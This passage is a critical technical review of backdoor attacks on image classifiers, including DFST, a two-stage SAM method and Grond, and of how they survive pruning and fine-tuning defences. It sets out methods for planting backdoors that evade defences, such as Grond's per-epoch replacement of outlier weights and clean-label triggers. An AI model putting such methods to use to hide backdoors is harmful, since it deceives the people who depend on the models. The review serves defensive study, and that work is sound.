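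Xu, Koffas and colleagues ran the missing tests in 2025, with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

| Defence | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.23% | 100% |
| Fine-pruning | 94.79% | 93.84% |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 94.64% | 3.72% |
| Lipschitz-based pruning | 92.43% | 3.53% |
| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | 93.29% | 12.68% |

DFST's backdoor survived fine-pruning almost intact, but this is weak evidence that detoxification helped. In the same tests, the Blended attack, which does nothing to conceal its neurons, kept an ASR of 99.99% after fine-pruning. Fine-tuning alone cut DFST's ASR to 2.07% with a fifth as much clean data. The backdoor was not hard to remove by retraining, so it may have survived fine-pruning more because of that defense's settings than because of detoxification.

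Adversarial Neuron Pruning and Lipschitz-based pruning left no clear sign of a backdoor. Models without a backdoor misclassified 39% to 45% of the CIFAR-10 test images that Cheng and colleagues converted to the sunset style. If those errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, each class would receive 4% to 5% of the images, slightly more than the attack success rate after either of these two defenses. The 12.68% rate after Reconstructive Neuron Pruning is higher, so part of the backdoor may have remained.

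The Lipschitz result also suggests that DFST did not spread the response very far. A cutoff at three standard deviations can delete at most 10% of a layer's neurons, and one at two standard deviations at most 20%. Deleting a small minority in each layer was enough to disable the backdoor, so it resembles the example with three indispensable neurons more than the one with ten. The same rule left BadNets, a much cruder attack, with an ASR of 49.02%.

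Detoxification suppresses simple features, but a neuron's weights can still be unusual afterward. It changes what the neuron responds to and how strongly, without limiting the weights that produce the response. Subtle features might even require larger weights. If the trigger shifts a neuron's input by 0.1 instead of 1, the neuron needs a weight ten times as large to produce the same rise in output. Lipschitz-based pruning measures these weights, so an attacker who wants to evade it has to bring the outlying ones back into the normal range, as Grond does during training.

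A stronger version of DFST may be possible. Cheng and colleagues report that more rounds and a more complex injector make the backdoor harder to detect, whereas Xu, Koffas and colleagues used the default settings, on an architecture that the original experiments did not include. But more rounds would still not add a penalty on large weights.

### Two stages of training

Pham and colleagues wanted a backdoor that fine-tuning could not erase. Liu and colleagues had warned in 2018 that an attacker might choose weights near a minimum of the error on clean data, where fine-tuning has little effect. The sequential method searches for such weights.

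The attacker divides the training data into a large set $D_0$ of clean and poisoned images and a smaller set $D_1$ of clean images. Stage one trains on $D_0$ and produces a backdoored model with weights $\theta_0$. Stage two continues from those weights on clean images alone, in small steps, and minimises

$$L(D_1;\theta)+R(\theta_0,\theta)$$

where $L$ is the average error and $R$ discourages the model from forgetting what it learned in stage one. One version of this penalty is

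$$R(\theta_0,\theta)=\sum_j F_j\,(\theta_j-\theta_{0,j})^2$$

with $F_j$ an estimate of how much weight $j$ mattered in stage one. The more a weight mattered, the more it costs to change it.

Stage two imitates the defender's fine-tuning under conditions that preserve the backdoor. By the end, the clean error and its gradient are small, so later fine-tuning changes the weights little. Pham and colleagues measured much smaller gradients at the start of fine-tuning than in an ordinary backdoored model. The small steps in stage two are essential. When they used larger steps and no penalty, stage two itself erased the backdoor, leaving an ASR of 7.07%.

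### Sharpness-aware minimisation

Stage one also differs from ordinary training. It uses sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which minimises the worst error within a short distance $\rho$ of the current weights:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\epsilon\|_2\le\rho}\;L(D_0;\theta+\epsilon)$$

At each step, SAM moves the weights slightly in the direction that raises the error fastest and computes the gradient there. It then returns to the original weights and updates them with that gradient. This steers training away from narrow minima, where a small change in the weights raises the error sharply, and towards flat ones.

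Near a minimum, moving the weights by a distance $d$ raises the error by at most about $\tfrac12 h d^2$, where $h$ is the largest curvature. If $d$ is 0.1, this bound is 0.5 when $h$ is 100 and 0.005 when $h$ is 1. Pham and colleagues use the bound to explain why the backdoor survives both stage two and the defender's fine-tuning.

The argument is weaker when applied to the defender's fine-tuning. The bound omits the slope of the backdoor error, which should be close to zero after stage one because that stage minimises the error. But stage two mainly minimises the clean error, so the backdoor error may have a slope by the time the defender receives the model. The experiments are better evidence. The table gives the ASR of a ResNet-18 with a BadNets trigger on CIFAR-10 after two repairs. Sharpness-aware fine-tuning is a defence that retrains the model with SAM.

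| Attacker's training | ASR after ordinary fine-tuning | ASR after sharpness-aware fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.79% | 2.5% |
| Ordinary, with SAM | 3.14% | 99.99% |
| Two stages, without SAM | 40.52% | 6.13% |
| Two stages, with SAM | 100% | 100% |

A flat minimum alone gave almost no protection from ordinary fine-tuning, and the two stages without it failed against sharpness-aware fine-tuning. Combining them kept the backdoor fully effective, although the protection was weaker on ten classes of ImageNet. There, sharpness-aware fine-tuning reduced the ASR of a Blended trigger to between 36% and 63%, depending on the penalty in stage two.

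### Flat minima and pruning scores

In principle, a flat minimum should make sensitivity-based pruning less accurate. Adversarial Neuron Pruning searches for small disturbances to neurons that sharply increase the clean error. Stage one trains on both clean and poisoned images, so SAM directly reduces how much such a disturbance can increase that error. If disturbing a backdoor neuron hardly changes the clean error, the defence is less likely to mask it.

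However, the two methods measure changes to the weights differently. SAM limits the total distance the weights move, usually to well below 1, while Wu and Wang let every neuron's weights change by a fixed percentage at once. If a network's weights have a combined length of 30, changing them all by 30% moves them a distance of 9. A minimum that is flat within SAM's limit can still be steep over that longer distance.

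Flatness over a fixed distance also depends on how a network divides its weights between layers. If a signal passes through two weights of 1, moving the pair by a distance of 0.1 can raise their product by about 15%. If the weights are instead 10 and 0.1, the network computes the same function, but moving them by the same distance can double the product. Increasing each weight by 10% raises the product by 21% in both cases. SAM could therefore find a flatter minimum partly by rebalancing weights, and this rebalancing would not change the scores in Adversarial Neuron Pruning.

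Flatness might also help the attacker by spreading the trigger response across more neurons. Suppose the backdoor adds 6 to the attacker's class through connections with a weight of 1. If one neuron with an output of 6 supplies all of it, moving the connection weights by a distance of 0.1 can lower the total by 0.6. If nine neurons with outputs of 2/3 supply it together, the same distance can lower the total by at most 0.2. Deleting one of the nine then lowers the total by 2/3 instead of 6. This would protect the backdoor from several pruning rules, but Pham and colleagues did not measure how many neurons carried the response.

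### The pruning tests

Pham and colleagues compared the sequential backdoor with one from ordinary training, using the BadNets trigger for both. They tested ResNet-18, VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on both CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, pruning filters one by one from the last layers of each network. They conclude that the sequential method "in general" makes a model more resistant to pruning, but they report only curves of accuracy and ASR, without summary numbers.

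Their explanation is that Liu and colleagues prune neurons with low sensitivity to clean data, while SAM makes the weights more stable under disturbance. This confuses a neuron's response to clean data with its stability under weight changes. Dormancy-based pruning ranks neurons by their output on clean images, and a neuron that is inactive on all of them can stay inactive in a flat minimum. Small changes to the weights of a neuron far below its threshold do not affect the clean error, so SAM does not push it to become active on clean images. A trigger response shared across neurons would be a more convincing explanation. The tests compared only the complete method with ordinary training, so they do not show whether flatness or stage two was responsible.

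They tested only one pruning defence, sequential filter pruning. They cite Adversarial Neuron Pruning but did not test against it, even though it is the method that flatness should affect most directly. They also did not test Lipschitz-based pruning or Reconstructive Neuron Pruning.

Backdoors that survive sharpness-aware fine-tuning may also have some protection against Lipschitz-based pruning, though the reason to expect this is indirect. Pham and colleagues suggest that the fine-tuning works by shrinking the large weights of backdoor neurons. If so, a backdoor that survives it may not depend on such weights, and Lipschitz-based pruning would have fewer outliers to delete.

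They also argue that the sequential method should preserve the base attack's effectiveness against other kinds of defence. This would help BadNets little, because Adversarial Neuron Pruning reduced its ASR to 1.06% in the 2025 tests by Xu, Koffas and colleagues.

### What the two procedures cost

Both procedures need a supply-chain attacker with full control of training. For DFST, Cheng and colleagues report about 5 hours on one graphics card to train the trigger generator, 15 to 90 minutes for the initial poisoning and 1 to 2.5 hours for detoxification. In the sequential method, stage one makes 150 passes through the mixed data with SAM, which computes two gradients per step instead of the usual one. Stage two adds 100 passes through a clean set less than an eighth as large.

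DFST's trigger has no visible patch, and Cheng and colleagues argue that it looks more natural than earlier triggers, but it still changes the image substantially. Models without a backdoor correctly classified only 55% to 61% of the sunset-style images on CIFAR-10 and 65% on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. On that subset, an Instagram filter and an artificial reflection each reduced accuracy slightly less. The attacker also has to run every image through the generator, so an object placed in front of a camera could not serve as the trigger. The sequential method does not change the trigger, which in the pruning tests was a coloured square in the corner of the image.

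Neither attack lowers clean accuracy much on the smaller datasets. After detoxification, DFST's six models on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB ranged from 1.8 points less accurate than the original clean models to 0.3 points more accurate, with ASRs of 97.0% to 99.9%. Face recognition was harder, with poisoning alone lowering accuracy by about 2.5 points and achieving an ASR of only 85.2% on one network and 92.0% on the other.

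Pham and colleagues compare the sequential method's accuracy with that of an ordinary backdoored model, so how much accuracy it loses relative to a clean model is unknown. With the BadNets trigger, a ResNet-18 backdoored by the sequential method was slightly more accurate than the ordinary backdoored one on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, and its ASR before any defence was 100%. On the ten ImageNet classes, the version without a penalty in stage two lost up to 3.6 points of accuracy, and its ASR fell as low as 94.27%. With a penalty, accuracy fell by at most about one point.

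## Grond: pruning inside the training loop

Grond is a supply-chain attack that limits how large a backdoor neuron's weights can become. DFST suppresses simple features and the sequential method looks for flat minima, but neither sets such a limit. Xu and Koffas propose Grond in the 2025 paper that also retested DFST and DFBA. The attacker repeatedly applies a form of Lipschitz-based pruning during training, so the network has to learn the trigger without relying on the neurons this rule would select.

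### Prominent neurons in earlier attacks

To find out why earlier attacks failed, Xu and Koffas calculated the trigger-activated change (TAC) of 512 neurons in ResNet-18 models with different backdoors. The values were much higher than in benign models, and a few neurons stood out from the rest. They then tried a range of TAC thresholds, zeroing the weights of every neuron above each one. For each of the ten attacks they tested this way, at least one threshold removed the backdoor and kept clean accuracy high.

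Both TAC and the choice of threshold require the true trigger, so the experiment shows that the backdoor neurons were separable, but not that a real defender could find them. Two of the ten attacks, Narcissus and Adap-blend, kept a high ASR under several practical pruning rules. More generally, Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* that the scores defenders can compute often agree poorly with TAC.

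An attack can survive pruning because the defender's score misses neurons that would have been easy to remove. It can also survive because no small set of neurons carries the backdoor separately from the clean task, in which case even pruning by TAC would not help. Grond is designed to survive in the second way.

### A faint trigger that borrows from the target class

Grond's trigger is an adversarial perturbation, a small change to an image calculated to make a network misclassify it. Many such perturbations are specific to one image, but Grond adds the same pattern $\delta$ to every image. To find the pattern, the attacker trains a separate classifier on clean data, called the surrogate model, and solves

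$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\ell\big(f_s(x+\delta),\,t\big)$$

where $f_s$ is the surrogate, $t$ is the target class and $\varepsilon$ is the most that any pixel value may change. On CIFAR-10 the limit is 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, which makes the pattern very hard to see.

The attacker adds this pattern to some training images of the target class and leaves their labels correct. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the target class is "bird", and a poisoning rate of 5% means altering 2,500 of the 50,000 training images, or half of the bird images. The network learns to treat the pattern as further evidence of a bird. Xu and Koffas argue that it can learn this with few conspicuous changes because the pattern already contains features the network associates with birds.

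A faint pattern can have a large effect when many small changes add up. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 pixel values. Suppose these run from 0 to 1, and the score for "bird" rises or falls by 0.02 per unit change in each. If every value moves by the limit of 8/255, about 0.031, in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by 3,072 × 0.02 × 0.031, or about 1.9. If the directions are random, most of the effects cancel and the score typically changes by about $\sqrt{3072}$ × 0.02 × 0.031, or 0.035.

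Xu and Koffas changed only the trigger and measured the ASR before any defence. Random noise within the same limit had an ASR of 1.28%, a separate adversarial perturbation for each image reached 69.33%, and the universal perturbation reached 98.04%.

Since the trigger is designed to fool networks, part of its ASR could come from the pattern itself rather than a backdoor. On CIFAR-10 this part is probably small. A ResNet-18 trained with the same trigger but without Grond's special training had an ASR of only 3.97% after Lipschitz-based pruning, while its clean accuracy was still 91.15%. This control is imperfect because the pruning may have made the network less sensitive to small input changes in general. A better control would apply the trigger to a model trained only on clean data, but Xu and Koffas do not report that result.

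### Replacing outliers after every epoch

The other part of Grond is a training procedure called Adversarial Backdoor Injection. After each epoch, the attacker scores every neuron by its Lipschitz bound and changes the weights of the outliers:

$$\theta_l^{(k)}\leftarrow\begin{cases}\operatorname{mean}(\theta_l) & \text{if }\;\sigma\big(\theta_l^{(k)}\big)>\mu^{(l)}+u\,s^{(l)}\\[4pt]\theta_l^{(k)} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

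Here $\theta_l^{(k)}$ contains the weights of neuron $k$ in layer $l$, and $\sigma$ is its score. The condition has the same form as the one in Lipschitz-based pruning, but the attacker chooses $u$. The attacker replaces an outlier's weights with the average weights of all the neurons in its layer instead of deleting the outlier.

Suppose each neuron in the original four-neuron example has two weights: (1.0, 0) for A, (−1.2, 0) for B, (3, 4) for C and (0, 0.3) for D. The lengths of these vectors are the Lipschitz bounds from that example, 1.0, 1.2, 5.0 and 0.3, and only C is above the cutoff of 3.71 at $u=1$. The average of the four vectors is (0.7, 1.075), whose length is about 1.28. Replacing C's weights with this average lowers the cutoff to about 1.33, and no neuron exceeds it.

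In this tiny layer, the average still points in nearly the same direction as C's old weights. In a layer of 512 neurons, C would contribute only 1/512 of the average, so the replacement would erase almost all of its response to the trigger. Training then continues, and the network can learn the trigger again. If another neuron develops unusually large weights as a result, the attacker replaces those too. The attacker doesn't replace ordinary weights, so a response shared among many neurons with such weights survives. Xu and Koffas compare this to adversarial training with the roles reversed, because it makes the backdoor resistant to a defence.

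Zeroing the outliers, as a defender would, kept training from converging. Xu and Koffas do not explain why, but one possible cause is batch normalisation. If a channel's weights are all zero, its output has no variance across the batch, so the normalisation divides by almost zero and the next gradient can be extremely large. Giving the channel average weights instead avoids this problem because its output still varies from image to image.

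The attack and the defence score neurons slightly differently. Xu and Koffas's attack uses the weights before batch normalisation, whereas Zheng and colleagues' defence treats a convolution and the batch normalisation after it as a single layer and scores the combined weights. A neuron with ordinary convolutional weights but an unusually large normalisation factor could therefore pass the attacker's check and fail the defender's.

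The procedure also has to change for transformers, whose attention layers have no convolutional channels. The attacker scores each attention head, one of several parallel units in the layer, by the largest singular value of its weights, and halves the weights of outliers instead of replacing them. Xu and Koffas tested these models against retraining defences but not against pruning, so all the pruning results for Grond come from convolutional networks.

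### Four pruning defences on CIFAR-10

Xu and Koffas ran the four pruning defences at their default settings on ResNet-18 models trained at three poisoning rates. The table gives clean accuracy before the slash and ASR after it, both in per cent.

| Defence | 5% poisoned | 1% poisoned | 0.5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.43 / 98.04 | 94.26 / 93.51 | 94.36 / 92.91 |
| Fine-pruning | 93.09 / 99.73 | 93.31 / 96.32 | 93.32 / 90.96 |
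| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 91.43 / 94.01 | 92.94 / 91.48 | 93.87 / 84.04 |
| Lipschitz-based pruning | 93.29 / 87.89 | 94.33 / 87.56 | 94.52 / 86.82 |
| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | 91.83 / 85.22 | 92.13 / 94.87 | 91.99 / 84.63 |

Grond kept an ASR of at least 84% in all twelve tests. Each of the twelve existing attacks in the comparison fell below 60% against at least one of the four defences. Narcissus and Adap-blend came closest to Grond, each falling below 60% against only one defence.

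Some of these tests are harder to pass than others. Fine-pruning is the easiest, since six of the twelve existing attacks also kept an ASR above 90% against it. Surviving Lipschitz-based pruning is expected of a model trained against nearly the same rule, though the defence still lowered ASR by about ten percentage points at the 5% rate. Adversarial Neuron Pruning and Reconstructive Neuron Pruning provide better evidence because neither was part of the training. AdvDoor, an existing attack that used the same trigger and target class without Adversarial Backdoor Injection, kept an ASR of only 28.83% against the first and 44.60% against the second.

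The defender lost at most 2.4 points of accuracy in these tests, and none under Lipschitz-based pruning at the two lower poisoning rates. A defender willing to lose more accuracy might have weakened the backdoor further.

### GTSRB and ImageNet200

Xu and Koffas tested only one pruning defence, Lipschitz-based pruning, on two further datasets, GTSRB and a 200-class subset of ImageNet. On GTSRB, with a ResNet-18, the pruning lowered Grond's ASR from 95.36% to 93.19% and clean accuracy from 95.83% to 91.28%. On ImageNet200, with InceptionNeXt, a newer convolutional network, it lowered ASR from 94.11% to 93.83% and clean accuracy from 80.92% to 80.29%.

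The GTSRB result is the more informative of the two because Grond withstood the same defence that reduced six of the eight existing attacks on that dataset to an ASR below 20%. However, the GTSRB trigger could change pixel values by up to 16 instead of 8. AdvDoor used the same trigger and kept an ASR of 66.39%, so the stronger trigger may account for part of Grond's result.

On ImageNet200, six of the eight existing attacks kept an ASR above 60%, and AdvDoor stayed at 100%. Lipschitz-based pruning was weak in this setting, so surviving it is little evidence for Grond's design. *SoK* (2025), an evaluation of backdoor defences, likewise found most defences fragile on the full ImageNet dataset, even at low poisoning rates.

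### Defences that take the attack into account

Xu and Koffas also tested two defences aimed at Grond's own components. In one, they gave the defender the true trigger and deleted the neurons with the highest TAC, as they had for the ten earlier attacks. This time clean accuracy fell as they deleted neurons, and they conclude that the backdoor neurons are hard to distinguish from benign ones. Few neurons stood out in a plot of TAC for the layer before the classifier.

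Xu and Koffas interpret this as a backdoor spread over many neurons. The backdoor could instead use the neurons that recognise birds, since the trigger borrows features of that class. Deleting those neurons would damage accuracy on birds but should leave most other classes intact. Per-class accuracy would help distinguish the two explanations, but Xu and Koffas give only the overall figure. AdvDoor provides some evidence for their explanation. It uses the same bird-like trigger, yet deleting its high-TAC neurons removed the backdoor without much harm to accuracy, so the trigger alone does not make the backdoor neurons inseparable from those needed for normal classification.

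The other test added noise to the weights and biases of the batch normalisation layers. At the highest noise level, Grond's clean accuracy fell from 94.16% to 84.30% while its ASR rose from 98.04% to 99.74%. A benign model's accuracy fell by a similar amount, from 94.76% to 82.43%.

This test is less demanding than Adversarial Neuron Pruning, which searches for the most damaging disturbance and uses it to choose which neurons to prune. Noise that does not target the backdoor is not especially likely to remove it. The rise in ASR might help a defender. Wu and Wang found that when disturbed backdoored networks make mistakes, they mostly predict the attacker's class. If Grond under noise also misclassified clean images mainly as birds, the mistakes would reveal the target, but the published figures do not break them down by class.

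A defender could adapt more directly by lowering the cutoff in Lipschitz-based pruning. The attacker trains against one value of $u$, so choosing a smaller value would delete neurons that the attacker's check had allowed. It would also delete more of the useful neurons, and which effect would matter more is unknown because Xu and Koffas used the default cutoff.

### What the injection step contributes

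Xu and Koffas call Adversarial Backdoor Injection "the key component" in resisting defences that work on the parameters. To support this, they used the universal trigger to train CIFAR-10 models with and without the injection step, then applied Lipschitz-based pruning and sharpness-aware fine-tuning to the models. The table gives clean accuracy and ASR in per cent.

| Network | Injection step | No defence | Lipschitz-based pruning | Sharpness-aware fine-tuning |
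|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | No | 93.86 / 98.61 | 91.15 / 3.97 | 91.80 / 51.77 |
| ResNet-18 | Yes | 93.43 / 98.04 | 93.29 / 87.89 | 92.02 / 80.07 |
| InceptionNeXt | No | 87.81 / 96.81 | 87.72 / 96.57 | 87.06 / 2.37 |
| InceptionNeXt | Yes | 87.06 / 96.86 | 86.93 / 96.87 | 86.50 / 92.02 |

On ResNet-18, Lipschitz-based pruning almost eliminated the backdoor when training omitted the injection step, but the attack success rate stayed at 87.89% when training included it.

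For InceptionNeXt, the step made no meaningful difference against Lipschitz-based pruning, which already failed without it. ASR after pruning was 96.57% without the step and 96.87% with it. The step helped only against sharpness-aware fine-tuning, where it raised ASR from 2.37% to 92.02%.

This second result is hard to reconcile with the proposed mechanism. According to Xu and Koffas, sharpness-aware fine-tuning removes backdoors by correcting unusually large weights, and the injection step protects the backdoor by reducing those weights in advance. But Lipschitz-based pruning also targets large weights, and in the InceptionNeXt model without the injection step, it found none that mattered to the backdoor. If the model had no such weights, the injection step should have had little to replace. Perhaps they appeared earlier in training and later vanished, or perhaps the two defences respond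 to different kinds of large weight. The ablation cannot distinguish between these possibilities, and it does not include Adversarial Neuron Pruning or Reconstructive Neuron Pruning.

A test with a different trigger helps separate the effects of Grond's two parts. Xu and Koffas kept the injection step but replaced the universal perturbation with a small picture of a car pasted onto the image. With "airplane" as the target class and correct labels on the poisoned images, Lipschitz-based pruning lowered ASR only from 94.42% to 93.50%. A backdoor can therefore resist this pruning method without a trigger tuned to the target class. The universal perturbation makes the trigger hard to see, and it seems to matter more against retraining than against pruning, since sharpness-aware fine-tuning cut ASR with the car picture to 31.37%.

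### Adding the step to other attacks

The injection step does not depend on a particular trigger, so Xu and Koffas added it to ten existing attacks and ran Adversarial Neuron Pruning. The step substantially raised ASR after pruning for BadNets, Blend, AdvDoor, Narcissus and Adap-blend, but only slightly for WaNet, IAD and Bpp. Without a defence, it generally left accuracy and ASR unchanged.

Xu and Koffas suggest that WaNet, IAD and Bpp change the input so little that the network needs prominent internal features to detect the trigger. Suppressing those features would then leave the network no other good way to detect it. But Grond's trigger is also very faint, so faintness cannot be the whole explanation. Grond may differ because the attacker optimises its pattern to exploit sensitivity that an ordinary classifier already has. An ordinary classifier lacks this sensitivity to a slight warping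 of the image, as in WaNet, so the network has to develop it during backdoor training.

The step helped some attacks much more than others, and the comparison covers only one pruning defence. These limits qualify the paper's claim that the step generalises to all the attacks it evaluated.

### What Grond costs the attacker

Grond needs control of the training process because the attacker must alter weights after every epoch. Xu and Koffas tried to achieve the same result by changing only the training data. They added the trigger to a small number of correctly labelled images from other classes, hoping to weaken the link between the trigger and the target class just enough to avoid creating conspicuous neurons. The most effective version had an ASR of 90.78% before any defence but only 5.84% after Lipschitz-based pruning. An attacker who can only poison the data would therefore need a different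 method.

The attacker also has to train the surrogate model on clean data before training the victim. The surrogate can have a different architecture from the victim, although this does not always work equally well.

Without a defence, Grond performs slightly worse than many other attacks. At a 5% poisoning rate, ten of the twelve existing attacks had a higher ASR than Grond's 98.04%, and at lower rates Grond's ASR fell to about 93%. In the ablation, the injection step reduced accuracy by 0.43 points on ResNet-18 and 0.75 on InceptionNeXt. A customer would be unlikely to notice losses this small.

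Detection is a greater risk. Xu and Koffas trained 20 models at each poisoning rate and ran five detectors on them. The table shows how many models each detector flagged.

| Detector | 5% poisoned | 1% poisoned | 0.5% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Tabor | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| BTI-DBF | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| FeatureRE | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Unicorn | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All five detectors try to reconstruct a trigger, some from the pixels and others from the network's internal features. None flagged more than a quarter of the models, but with samples of only 20, five detections are compatible with a true rate of anywhere from about 9% to 49%. A defender could also run several detectors, which at the 5% poisoning rate would together have caught between 5 and 13 of the 20 models, depending on how much their detections overlapped. The table doesn't include false alarm rates for clean models,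 which a defender would need to judge how much to trust a detection.

Grond's stealth has been shown in experiments against particular defences. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, criticise Grond for relying on heuristics without a formal guarantee. Their own attack hides a sparse change to the weights under random noise. They prove that, under a standard computational hardness assumption, no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from a clean model with similar noise. The guarantee covers detection but not removal, and they recommend that defenders look for repairs that don't require detecting a backdoor first.

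### The lack of independent replication

No independent group appears to have published a rerun of Grond, so its pruning results rest on one set of experiments. Results of this kind can vary a lot between laboratories. *TARE* (2026) compares its own BadNets models with those of BackdoorBench, a public collection of attacks and defences. The attack, the architecture and the amount of clean data were the same, but after fine-tuning the mean ASR was 1.5% in BackdoorBench's models and 36.9% in *TARE*'s. The two groups had trained the poisoned models differently. Changing the learning rate alone did not close the gap, and the cause remains unknown.

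Grond's results also suggest that outcomes vary between training runs. Xu and Koffas tested a version in which the attacker poisons images from any class and changes their labels to the target class. After Lipschitz-based pruning, its attack success rate was 100% at a 5% poisoning rate, 40.83% at 1% and 97.03% at 0.5%. If the success rate changed steadily with the poisoning rate, the 1% result would fall between the other two, so results may differ by tens of percentage points from one run to the next.

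## Attacks that survive pruning without being designed to

Grond resists pruning because its training loop includes a pruning rule. Some other attacks also survive pruning, although their designers had other aims. Xu and Koffas compared several of them on CIFAR-10. BadNets pastes a small patch onto the image, and Blend mixes a noise pattern into it. The label-consistent attack, Narcissus and Adap-blend were designed to make the poisoned training data harder to notice. The table gives clean accuracy before the slash and ASR after it, both in per cent.

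| Defence | BadNets | Blend | Label-consistent | Narcissus | Adap-blend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.13 / 100 | 94.42 / 100 | 94.31 / 100 | 93.58 / 99.64 | 92.74 / 99.67 |
| Fine-pruning | 92.42 / 71.71 | 93.08 / 99.99 | 92.22 / 93.57 | 93.49 / 96.54 | 92.06 / 95.50 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | 91.60 / 1.06 | 93.57 / 0.33 | 91.02 / 24.43 | 89.76 / 49.18 | 86.48 / 67.73 |
| Lipschitz-based pruning | 88.99 / 49.02 | 90.30 / 0.54 | 90.96 / 0.38 | 93.19 / 97.82 | 92.49 / 99.62 |
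| Reconstructive Neuron Pruning | 84.04 / 13.82 | 94.63 / 57.98 | 82.70 / 33.60 | 91.10 / 94.59 | 78.63 / 1.56 |

### The weakness of the dormancy rule

All five attacks kept an ASR above 70% after fine-pruning. Blend's ASR was still 99.99%, but Adversarial Neuron Pruning reduced it to 0.33% while lowering accuracy by only 0.85 points. The neurons that Blend depended on could therefore be removed with little loss of accuracy, and fine-pruning failed because it did not identify them.

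One possible reason is that a mean activation combines how often a neuron fires with how strongly. A backdoor neuron that outputs 10 on one clean image in twenty and zero on the rest has a mean of 0.5. A useful neuron that outputs 0.3 on every image has a lower mean, so the defender deletes it first. If enough useful neurons have low means, accuracy falls to the defender's limit before the defender deletes the backdoor neuron.

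Xu and Koffas expected fine-pruning to be the weakest of the four defences, because it follows the usual practice for compressing networks and is not tailored to backdoors.

The result also depends on the version of the attack. In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, Li, Li and colleagues (2020) pruned models with BadNets and Blend backdoors on a 200-class subset of ImageNet and a set of celebrity faces. Deleting 20% of the neurons in the last convolutional layer sharply reduced both attacks' success rates, and Blend's fell below 10%. Their Blend trigger was a faint white square in one corner, whereas Xu and Koffas mixed random noise into the image. The image sizes and poisoning rates also differed, so the two experiments do not show which difference mattered.

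Li and colleagues' attack uses a trained network to hide a short text string in each image, and the resulting pixel changes differ from image to image. Its attack success rate stayed above 95% on both datasets after 20% of the backdoored network's neurons were deleted. Li and colleagues suggest that a network needs only a few independent neurons to recognise a simple, fixed trigger, and that the neurons for a more complicated trigger may overlap with those for clean images. They did not examine the neurons to check this.

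Two results make that explanation doubtful. Li and colleagues also tested each image with a trigger made for a different image. ASR fell to 23.3% on ImageNet but stayed at 98.1% on faces, so the face model had learned something common to all the triggers, and its backdoor still resisted pruning. The trigger in another attack, IAD, also varies between images, but fine-pruning reduced its ASR to 1.22% in Xu and Koffas's comparison.

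### Clean-label poisoning

In ordinary poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger to a picture of, say, a lorry and labels it "bird", so anyone who looks through the training data can see the wrong label. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker adds the trigger only to pictures of birds and doesn't change their labels.

This changes how hard training pushes the network to learn the trigger. For a classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy error, an example with label $y$ pushes the score $z_y$ for that label upwards by

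$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial z_y}=1-p_y$$

where $p_y$ is the probability the network currently assigns to the label. If the network gives the mislabelled lorry a 1% chance of being a bird, the push is 0.99. If it gives a triggered picture of a bird a 95% chance, the push is 0.05, about a twentieth as large. A clean-label backdoor is therefore harder to plant, but training also has less reason to build neurons with an unusually strong response to the trigger.

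Some attacks compensate for the weaker push. According to *Temporal Poisoning*, the label-consistent attack perturbs the poisoned images so that their normal content is hard to classify. This lowers $p_y$ and makes the network rely more on the trigger. Narcissus, like Grond, uses a trigger that exploits features of the target class.

If a trigger resembles the target class, the backdoor may rely on neurons that clean inputs also use, because training changes a neuron's outgoing weights in proportion to its activation. Suppose that early in training the trigger raises the output of a bird-detecting neuron by 2.0 and that of a spare neuron by 0.1. The trigger then strengthens the bird detector's connection to the class "bird" twenty times as fast as the spare neuron's. The network may learn the trigger mainly by strengthening a connection it already uses to recognize birds, and a defender who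 prunes the bird detector also makes the network worse at recognizing them.

The results for Narcissus fit this account. Its ASR stayed above 94% against three of the four defences, while the fourth, Adversarial Neuron Pruning, reduced it to 49.18% with a loss of 3.82 points of accuracy. Correct labels alone are evidently not enough for an attack to survive pruning, since the label-consistent attack also keeps its labels correct and Lipschitz-based pruning reduced its ASR to 0.38%.

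Attacks that combine a target-like trigger with correct labels do not always survive pruning either. Xu and Koffas tested this combination when they ran Grond without its injection step, and Lipschitz-based pruning still reduced ASR to 3.97%. One difference is that their trigger could change each pixel by up to 8 levels out of 255, while the Narcissus trigger could change it by up to 16. A larger change may activate more of the target class's existing neurons.

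As with Grond's trigger, part of the Narcissus trigger's ASR may come from the pattern itself, and pruning would not remove that part. The comparison does not include the trigger's ASR on a clean model, so the size of this effect is unknown.

### Adap-blend and conflicting labels

*Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* presents Adap-blend, an attack designed to make the internal activations of poisoned and clean training images hard to tell apart. The attacker mixes a trigger picture into some training images, then gives some of these the target label and leaves the correct labels on the rest. The trigger varies during training, and the attacker uses a stronger version of it afterwards.

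The conflicting labels limit how strongly the network should respond to the trigger. Suppose that a fraction $c$ of the triggered images keep their own labels and that the network cannot tell which ones. Its error is then lowest when it assigns the target class a probability of $1-c$, which requires the target's score to exceed the true class's by

$$\ln\frac{1-c}{c}$$

With no correctly labelled triggered images, $c$ is zero and training keeps increasing the gap without limit. If a quarter of the triggered images keep their correct labels, the best gap is ln 3, or about 1.1. Suppose the target's score on a clean image is 4 points below the true class's. The training trigger then needs to add only 5.1 to the gap. If a trigger twice as strong adds twice as much, the gap at test time is 6.2, and the attack works reliably even though training never rewarded such a large response.

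A moderate response does not require extreme weights, which may be why Lipschitz-based pruning left Adap-blend at 99.62%. The calculation is simplified, because a network can memorise individual training images. The effect also depends on the trigger. Xu and Koffas added correctly labelled triggered images from other classes to Grond's data in place of its injection step, and the backdoor still did not survive Lipschitz-based pruning.

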